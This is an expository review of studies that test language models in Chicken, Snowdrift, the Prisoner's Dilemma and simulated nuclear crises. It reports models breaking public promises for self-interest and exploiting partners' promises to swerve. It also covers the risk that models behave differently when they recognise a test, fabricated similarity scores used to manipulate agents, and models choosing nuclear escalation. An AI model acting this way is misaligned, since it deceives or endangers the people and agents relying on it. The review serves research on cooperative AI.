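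*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found a related weakness in models of the same period. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in repeated games that rewarded self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but poorly in those that required coordination.

### Chicken with a severe crash

A more informative test of Chicken came three years later. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used these payoffs:

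| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

Compared with going straight, swerving gains 9 points if the other driver goes straight and loses 1 if the other driver swerves. These effects balance at the mixed equilibrium, where each driver swerves 90% of the time and goes straight 10% of the time. They crash in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of meetings. Both actions average −0.1 points, since going straight earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points 10% of the time.

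This table is also a standard Snowdrift game with b = 11 and c = 2, with 10 subtracted from every payoff. The cost-to-benefit ratio r is only 0.1, so a player who gives way loses little compared with what both players lose if neither does. Players who take turns swerving average 0, the same as if both always swerve.

Five models played this version: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Kundu and colleagues chose them partly to limit costs, so most were not their developers' strongest. The prompt called the actions A0 and A1, without any story about cars. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a whole-number percentage for each action. The researchers collected ten answers from each model in each condition.

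When the prompt contained only the game, the models mostly chose to swerve 90% of the time. This is better evidence of strategic reasoning than a high rate of cooperation alone, because a model that simply avoided danger would always swerve. The neutral labels also make it less likely that the models were reacting to the idea of a car crash. The models may still have recognised the game as Chicken from its payoffs and followed a textbook method for solving it.

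### Telling a model that the other player is similar

The main experiment tested how a model plays when told that its opponent reasons as it does. This situation could be common among AI agents, because two of them may run on the same model. The researchers told the model that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", and explained that this referred to how similarly the two would reason about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each player was trying to maximise its own points and that both could see the similarity score. At this stage the researchers chose the score themselves, without measuring any actual similarity.

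In Chicken, almost any stated similarity score made the models swerve more often, usually every time. Claude was an exception, swerving only 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%. The other exceptions were at a score of 0%, where Gemini swerved 70% of the time and Gemma never did. A model can justify going straight at 0% by assuming that a completely different opponent will do the opposite and swerve.

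That assumption is dangerous when both players make it. The next table shows what would happen if both players followed strategies in the observed range.

| Each player swerves | Chance of a crash | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 70% | 9% | −0.9 |
| 0% | 100% | −10 |

Two copies of Gemma would crash every time if they were told they had nothing in common. They would be wrong about each other, but even a correct similarity score of 0% might mean only that the two players' decisions are unrelated, so neither player could predict the other's choice from its own.

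If two models that each swerve 90% of the time switch to always swerving, each gains only 0.1 points per game. They also become easier to exploit, because an opponent that expects a model to swerve can go straight and get 1 point while the model gets −1.

### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues developed a theory of how similar players might reason. Each player assumes that if they change strategy, the other will make the same change with probability σ, the similarity between them. The players are at a similarity equilibrium if both use the same strategy and neither expects to gain by changing it. When σ = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player treats the other's strategy as fixed. When σ = 1, both players always change together, so the equilibrium is whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff.

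Suppose both drivers always swerve, and one considers going straight with a small probability ε. If the other driver doesn't change, the first gains ε on average. If the other makes the same change, each is equally likely to gain a point from the other or lose one, which cancels out, and they crash with probability ε². The average gain is therefore

(1 − σ)ε − 10σε².

When ε is small enough, this gain is positive for any similarity σ below 1. At 50% similarity, for example, going straight once in 100 meetings adds 0.0045 points on average. Always swerving is therefore stable only if the two players are 100% similar.

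To find the equilibrium at lower levels of similarity, let g be the probability that each driver goes straight. If one driver slightly increases g alone, that driver's payoff rises at a rate of 1 − 10g. If the other driver also increases g, the first driver's payoff falls at a rate of 1 + 10g. The two effects balance when

1 − 10g = σ(1 + 10g), which gives g = (1 − σ)/(10(1 + σ)).

| Similarity | Each player goes straight | Chance of a crash |
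|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 0.44% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The theory correctly predicts that players will swerve more often when they are more similar, but it predicts a gradual change, and most of the models changed abruptly. At 20% similarity, it predicts that each player will go straight about once in 15 meetings, whereas the models usually stopped going straight altogether. At 0% similarity, it predicts that players will go straight the ordinary 10% of the time, but Gemini did so 30% of the time and Gemma 100%. At high similarity, the predicted strategy is so close to always swerving that the results don't show whether a model is following the theory or has just become more cautious.

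### The same signal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Similarity had a different effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Kundu and colleagues tested nine models with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but went back to defecting at higher scores.

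In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory predicts a sudden switch from defection to cooperation as the score σ rises. If both players defect, each gets 1 point. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 points if the other also switches and 0 otherwise. The other switches with probability σ, so the player expects 2σ points, which is more than 1 when σ exceeds 1/2. Low scores therefore shouldn't affect a player, while high ones can turn complete defection into complete cooperation. In Chicken, players already swerve 90% of the time without any signal, so even a low score can remove most of the remaining risk, and raising it further changes little.

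To find out why models cooperated, the researchers had another language model check their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing their own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models increasingly used an argument called superrationality, which appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. According to this argument, players who reason identically will make the same decision, so each should choose the action that is best if both choose it.

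In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma examples, Claude made opposite choices given the same similarity score. Told that the other player was 80% similar, Claude cooperated in one answer because it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. This calculation assumes that the other player makes the opposite choice 20% of the time. In another answer, Claude defected, reasoning that two rational players would both notice that defecting earns more whatever the other does. Philosophers associate the first approach with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. The second fits causal decision theory, which considers only what the choice can cause.

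The second argument doesn't apply in Chicken because neither action is always better. This may be why GPT-5.4 mini, which ignored similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, was not among the exceptions in Chicken. Superrationality, by contrast, clearly favours swerving, since players get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. These justifications are only suggestive, because a model's written explanation may leave out some of what led to its answer.

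### Can a similarity score be trusted?

Similarity to another player is a good reason to cooperate only if it reflects how that player will behave. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models account for this in the Prisoner's Dilemma by telling them that a similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls recorded by an outside process. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma generally identified the score as meaningless, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

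The prompt's wording also affected some models' choices. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, instead of how similar they were, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before.

A false score could be more useful to an exploiter in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Chicken, going straight is worthwhile only if the other player is likely to swerve, so a score that persuades the other player to swerve makes going straight safe. An agent that could fake a high score would therefore have something like the advantage Schelling described of committing first, without giving up any of its options. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents, but they did not test this in Chicken.

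The researchers also calculated real scores by comparing pairs of models' answers to questions from existing tests. Most pairs scored between 62% and 99%, although agreement was much lower on very difficult academic questions. When the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with scores from tests of moral choice or personality, they achieved about 72% of the possible improvement over mutual defection. The researchers compared this with results from CoopEval, an earlier study in which some of them examined ways to support cooperation, such as repeated play, reputation and binding contracts. The method ranked second, but the comparison covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does not show how the method would rank in Chicken.

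### Volunteering and broken promises

Researchers also test language models on the volunteer's dilemma. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a version in which a player who volunteers gets $0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if someone else does and loses $5 if nobody does. Both choices average $0 when the chance that nobody else volunteers is one in six.

| Players | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers |
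|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 3% |
| 5 | 36% | 11% |

The study also includes other games, such as one in which diners split a restaurant bill equally, and reports that leading models easily break public promises for self-interest. The volunteer's dilemma is unusual because keeping a promise can be in a player's own interest. If everyone else decides not to volunteer because one player has promised to, that player gets $0 by keeping the promise and loses $5 by breaking it. The player gains by breaking it only if someone else volunteers anyway. Models that break promises in other games would therefore have less reason to do so here, provided they can tell that the others are relying on them.

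Chicken also appears in broader collections of games. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) includes it among games that researchers can vary by letting players communicate or move in turn. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models on Chicken, an auction, a market game and two other games.

Language models differ so much that it is risky to generalize about how they play any of these games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while for Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These figures combine different games, so they don't measure how often any of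 the models would swerve in Chicken. But they suggest that GPT-4's choices in 2023 are a poor guide to later models, even those from the same company.

### Does a higher cost change what models do?

In theory, a larger deduction for cooperating makes players cooperate less, and a worse crash makes them cooperate more. None of the studies above tests either prediction on language models in Snowdrift or Chicken. Lorè and Heydari used one Snowdrift payoff table, and Kundu and colleagues used one Chicken table with a crash penalty of 10 points.

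Comparing the two studies gives only a rough idea of which rule the models might be following. The table shows how often a player would cooperate under three simple rules.

| Rule | Snowdrift, 2023 | Chicken, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play the mixed equilibrium | 17% | 90% |
| Avoid any risk of the worst outcome | 100% | 100% |
| Play the best reply to someone who chooses at random | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 mostly defected in Snowdrift, which fits the mixed equilibrium and the third rule but not caution. Without a similarity score, the 2026 models mostly swerved 90% of the time in Chicken, which fits only the mixed equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is therefore the best overall match. But the two studies used different models, stories and ways of answering, so the difference in cooperation can't be attributed to the payoffs. GPT-4 also cooperated consistently when the players were described as friends,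 which shows that wording can outweigh the payoffs.

A better experiment would use the same models and prompt and change only one payoff. In Kundu and colleagues' table, a crash payoff of −2 would lower the equilibrium rate of swerving to 50%, and a payoff of −100 would raise it to 99%. A cautious player who always avoided the worst outcome would swerve every time in both cases, so the milder crash would make it much easier to tell that player from one who calculated the equilibrium. Raising the cost c in Snowdrift would also help, because equilibrium cooperation would fall while the cautious player kept cooperating.

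In the high-stakes scenarios of *GT-HarmBench* (2026), both models cooperated in 77% of Chicken games and 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Because these are different games, the comparison doesn't show how the severity of a crash in Chicken affects cooperation.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the stakes, though it used a different kind of group game. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost everything with probability p.

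A player who contributes an equal share of the target keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p) units, where p is the level of risk. The group does better by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by reaching the target when p is above it. Each of five models played ten games at each of 11 levels of risk between 0 and 1.

Four models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, although this could only lower their payoff. Removing the parts of the prompt that hinted at an equal split or said the group "must" reach the target didn't change the overall pattern. When the prompt stated that only a player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

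In separate questions, several models correctly identified which of the two strategies had the higher average payoff at different levels of risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount in the game, so miscalculation alone does not explain their failure to adapt. Huynh and colleagues also had single models play with five scripted partners who contributed 4 units in every round. These partners reached the target by themselves, so the model's best reply was to contribute nothing, just as a driver whose partner always shovels does best by staying in the car. None of the models consistently contributed nothing.

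These results give reason to doubt that a model that cooperates in one version of Snowdrift is responding to the cost of cooperating. They don't show how it would respond in Snowdrift, because the collective-risk game lacks Snowdrift's payoff ordering, T > R > S > P. In the collective-risk game, a player whose five partners contribute nothing can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so contributing alone is a waste, whereas in Snowdrift one player can clear the road alone.

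Other studies of stakes used dilemmas other than Snowdrift. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) extended FAIRGAME, a program for running repeated games between language models, with a Prisoner's Dilemma with scalable payoffs and a three-player public goods game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) then multiplied every payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, saw no qualitative change when they multiplied the payoffs of their single-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 or 10.

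Researchers who change the crash payoff in Chicken from −10 to −100 also need a second version in which every original payoff is multiplied by ten. The crash is worth −100 in both versions, but the equilibrium rate of swerving is 99% in the first and 90% in the second, the same as in the original game. A model that responds only to the size of the numbers would not distinguish between the two versions.

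## Do results from these games carry over to realistic settings?

So far, the general pattern of results has carried over to realistic settings better than the exact rates have. Most language models cooperate more in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when researchers present both games as realistic stories. But the wording can change how much some models cooperate, and adding a rule that sounds helpful can cause more crashes. A model that usually swerves when given a payoff table may behave quite differently when it advises a government in a stand-off.

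### Recognising a famous game

Textbooks cover Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, so a model has almost certainly read about both and could repeat a remembered solution that looks like strategic reasoning. *GT-HarmBench* asked models to classify its games into six types. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were correct about 97% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was correct 11% of the time.

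Models that are equally good at recognising games can still play them very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both classified about 91% of the games correctly, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 75% of the time and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast only 2% of the time. A good way to test whether a model is repeating a remembered answer is to change the payoffs so that the answer is wrong. A model that has only learned that drivers in Chicken should swerve half the time will keep doing so when a crash becomes a hundred times worse.

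A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *GT-HarmBench* checked for signs of this recognition by having another language model read 2,666 records of reasoning from ten models. It flagged nine records, including one of the 478 from Chicken. This is mildly reassuring, but five of the ten models supplied only summaries of their reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

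### Building the intended incentives

A story may describe a different game from the one its writer intended. Suppose a writer describes two states on the brink of war and labels the story "Chicken". If the writer adds that backing down would destroy the state, a reader could reasonably prefer war to backing down alone. Mutual defection is then better than cooperating with a defector, so the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

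Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, studied how often this kind of mistake occurs. They asked paid workers and an early language model to write scenarios for several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma but not Chicken. Numerical payoffs were hard to turn into stories, so they specified the players' preferences instead. Both sides had to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each had to prefer defecting whatever the other did, and one side's gain from defecting had to hurt the other.

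The researchers kept 58% of the workers' Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, many of them after editing. Of the 400 that the language model wrote, 34% passed a check by paid workers. The checking was also unreliable, and in the worst case judges accepted 85% of the invalid Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. If 40 of 100 scenarios were valid, and a judge accepted all of these and 85% of the other 60, 91 would pass and 51 of those would be invalid.

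The same approach would work for Chicken with three different questions:

- If the other side gives way, would you rather hold out than give way too? (T > R)
- If you give way, would you rather the other side gave way too? (R > S)
- If the other side is certain to hold out, would you rather give way? (S > P)

The answer to the last question distinguishes Chicken from the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is easy to get this answer wrong in a dramatic story, because raising the stakes often means making defeat sound unbearable.

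### Chicken in scenarios about AI risks

*GT-HarmBench* builds its scenarios from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving strategic interaction between several parties. It then matched each one to every game that seemed to fit, about three on average, and wrote a scenario for each match.

Each scenario has two first-person accounts of about 300 words, one for each side, with two named actions and payoffs between −10 and 10. GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios for realism and for whether they matched the intended game. Of 1,816 candidates, 1,535 passed, including 379 Chicken games.

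The pass rate for Chicken was 98%, but this check was not independent because the model was grading its own work. Two members of the research team also classified 30 of the stories, five for each game, and agreed with each other on 26. This doesn't show how often they named the intended game, and only five of the stories were for Chicken. A separate program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order for 378 of the 379 Chicken scenarios. However, the models in the main experiment received the stories without the numbers, so this check does not establish that the stories conveyed that order.

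The researchers tested 15 models from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They gave a model each side's account separately, asked it each time to recommend an action, and combined the two answers. Across all six games, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The table shows some results for two of the games. Its last column combines crashes with unusable answers.

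| Two copies of the same model | Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Chicken: both cooperate | Chicken: one gives way | Chicken: crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 27% | 31% | 42% |
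| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 13% | 10% |

DeepSeek's results are the clearest evidence that the difference between the games still affects models' choices when the games are presented as stories. DeepSeek nearly always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nearly always cooperated in Chicken, although both sets of stories were about high-stakes risks. Twelve of the 15 models cooperated more in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

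The reason could still be simple caution. When the researchers had a language model categorize the written reasoning of four models, avoiding a catastrophe came up more often in Chicken than in any other game.

Mutual cooperation was the only outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of the Chicken scenarios. In another 33%, it tied with the outcome where only one side gave way, and in the remaining 6%, the total was higher if only one side gave way. As a result, Grok 4.1 Fast reached the highest total in 54% of the scenarios, even though both copies cooperated in only 40%.

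The researchers tested how much the results depended on the exact payoffs by replacing them with random values in the same order. The best outcome changed in 67% of these trials in Chicken but never in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the trials also kept the players' total payoff from mutual cooperation (2R) above their total when only one defects (T + S). The ranking of the models over all six games hardly changed. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them makes the "right" choice in Chicken.

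### From stories to numbers

When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs and two neutral labels, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from about 50% to less than 3% across the 14 models tested both ways. In Chicken, the share of games that reached the highest total payoff barely changed, from 77% to 79%.

That stable average hides large changes in individual models:

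| Chicken games that reached the highest total | Story only | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 24% |

In a test that used only plain payoff tables, Grok 4.1 Fast would have looked almost as cooperative in Chicken as Claude Opus 4.5, although the two behaved very differently in the stories. Such a test could therefore have missed the models most likely to crash.

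The researchers also tested a version that kept the story and added the payoffs. This reduced the share of best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma combined. The GPT-5 models were among the most affected, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. Adding numbers seems to make some models treat the same situation as a game to win.

The order of the options can also matter. In a game where two players only had to pick the same option, models did well partly by choosing the one listed first. Their scores fell 10.5 points when the researchers shuffled the lists. The same habit could raise models' scores on a Chicken test that always lists the cooperative action first.

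### When players can talk or sign agreements

Outside a payoff table, agents can often talk, wait, walk away or change the rules. Suppose a driver in the Chicken game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 can also turn off the road for a guaranteed 1.5 points. A driver who expects the other to go straight would then turn off rather than swerve for 1 point, so a table with two actions no longer describes the choice. *GT-HarmBench* argues that failure in the simplest version is still informative, because repeated and sequential interactions build on the same conflict between individual and shared interests. It acknowledges that its benchmark cannot capture reputation, private information or moves made in turn.

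Five changes to the rules were tested on six models: messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties for breaking a contract, payments from one player to the other, and advice from a trusted mediator. On average over all the games, each change helped. Contracts raised the share of best outcomes by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it by 31.

In Chicken, two of the additions increased crashes, from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often went straight after learning that the other side would swerve.

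The payoffs predict this. In Stag Hunt, a hunter who trusts the other's promise to hunt the stag gains by hunting it too, but in Chicken, a driver who trusts the other's promise to swerve gains by going straight. If both drivers receive such a promise and act on it, they crash. The referee in Aumann's example prevented such crashes by telling each driver only their own move.

These results are limited because the researchers changed the rules only by adding text to the prompt. A contract that really bound both drivers to swerve would make a crash impossible, so the 38% measures how models respond to being told about a contract that nothing enforces. The mediator's text also recommended a specific action, so some of the 31-point gain may come from models following that advice.

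Communication had a better effect in experiments with people. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues paired people with one another and with a learning program in repeated games that included Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without communication, the program cooperated well with copies of itself but not consistently with people. When players could send short messages, mutual cooperation roughly doubled, and the program cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other.

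The program's messages matched its plans, whereas about half of the people lied at some point. Lying is also riskier in a repeated game, since a player who breaks a promise to swerve may face retaliation in the next round. The models in *GT-HarmBench* made only one choice, so they could not face retaliation. Researchers should therefore test communication in repeated games of Chicken before concluding that it makes AI agents more dangerous.

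### Cars that always stop

A pedestrian and a self-driving car approaching the same crossing are playing a version of Chicken in which both can delay and watch each other. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *When should the chicken cross the road?* as a series of steps in which the car and the pedestrian each choose a faster or slower speed. Whoever reaches the crossing first goes ahead, and they collide if they arrive together. Unlike drivers in the one-round game, each can use the other's earlier speed to judge who is likely to yield.

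In this model, pedestrians can make a car wait every time if they know it will always stop. Such a car has made the opposite commitment to a driver who throws away the steering wheel. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 1,000 by being hit. If the car fails to stop with probability q, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000q points on average, so stepping out is better whenever q is below one in a thousand.

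In 2018, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that self-driving cars' caution would let pedestrians cross with impunity and slow the cars down in cities. Both predictions come from a model of rational behaviour, so they depend on pedestrians knowing how the car will act and trusting it to work.

The street also differs from the standard game in important ways. A collision harms the pedestrian far more than the passengers, so the payoffs are asymmetric. A city can install traffic lights or fine people who step out, and a car can deter them with something much milder than a collision, such as its horn. If the horn takes 2 points from the pedestrian, stepping out stops being worthwhile once the car sounds it more than half the time. Designers who measured only how often the car yields would not learn whether it ever gets through the crossing.

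### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also placed language models in longer conflicts that look like Chicken. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) matched Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

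On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

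Some scenarios had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

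GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost to opponents that exploited this, but with one it escalated sharply and usually won. Payne takes this as a warning that a model that seems safe in one setting may be aggressive in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about the overthrow of the government.

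Threats seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three choices ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini made one of them deliberately. Payne's main text attributes the other two to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen, but some of the paper's footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own decision.

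The simulation mostly lacks Chicken's payoffs, so these alarming findings are limited evidence about Chicken. The side that escalates more takes territory from the other. A leader who holds back while the opponent escalates therefore loses territory, while one who matches the opponent keeps it but suffers damage to their forces. Payne gives no numerical payoffs for weighing the damage against the territory. If territory matters more, mutual escalation is better than giving way alone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payne also compares the structure of simultaneous moves to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

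The stories move the ordering of outcomes further from Chicken, because they make giving way hardly better than war, and it may be worse. In one, the side that hesitates faces "total annihilation". In another, defeat means the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. The simulation is most like Chicken at the top of the scale, where two all-out attacks destroy both sides, but even there a leader who expects an attack gains little by waiting.

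A model that refused every concession in this simulation might still swerve in Chicken. A designer could test this by letting the losing side keep its government and most of its territory, and by scoring any nuclear exchange as far worse for both sides than losing. If models still never gave way, that would be much stronger evidence of dangerous stubbornness. The present results come from only 21 games, so they are more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating how often any model escalates.

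### Measuring agents instead of games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma tests are unlikely to help. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but hard to apply elsewhere, while in complex games it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well. The essay also warns that results can be affected by how a game is worded, by famous games appearing in the training data, and by models noticing that they are being tested.

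Its other objection is that a model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate because it fails to find the higher payoff from defecting, which a better model might find. This objection is weaker against recent results than against older ones. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested mostly found the exact equilibrium of their Chicken game, so they evidently took into account the possible payoff from going straight. But the objection still applies to any test that reports only how often a model cooperates.

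The Foundation would rather measure the properties of agents that lead to cooperation or conflict. It lists 27, in five groups: an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication and commitments, its response to social norms, and its strategic ability. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. Several of the properties matter in Chicken, such as whether an agent can make credible commitments, whether it uses threats and how easily others can exploit it.

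Another property on the list is a preference for being ahead of others. Suppose an agent playing Chicken subtracts half of the other player's points from its own:

| Outcome | Own points | Other's points | Value to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect on a cooperator (T) | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate with a defector (S) | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defect (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

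This agent would rather crash than let the other driver win, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma for it. The same is true of any agent that subtracts more than a quarter, but less than all, of the other's points from its own. Researchers who measured this preference directly could predict a crash in many settings, but from a single game of Chicken they would learn only that the agent went straight.

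The two approaches are less opposed than the essay's opening suggests. The Foundation accepts that simulated games can test whether a set of properties leads to the predicted outcome, and admits that a poorly defined property could make earlier work obsolete. Researchers also have to measure properties with tasks, and a model may recognise these tasks or be confused by them, as with games.

### Checking a Chicken or Snowdrift test

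The evidence above suggests five things to look for in a test of this kind:

1. The researchers verified the payoff ordering in the form that the agents actually received. For a story, people who don't know the intended game should answer the three questions about T, R, S and P. For a simulated world, the researchers should measure an empirical payoff matrix.
2. They varied the cost of cooperating and the harm from mutual defection separately. An agent that cooperates at every level of both may just be cautious.
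3. They used unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does. Pairing different models in *GT-HarmBench* changed the average Chicken score by less than 1 percentage point, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost 8 points and Qwen3 8B gained 19. Even this was a mild test, because the researchers combined choices that the models had made without knowing anything about their partners.
4. They varied the wording. At a minimum, this means comparing a story with a plain payoff table, using neutral names for the actions and changing the order in which the options appear.
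5. They reported what happened to both players. A cooperation rate of 50% can mean that one driver always swerves and the other never does, or that both toss a coin and sometimes crash.
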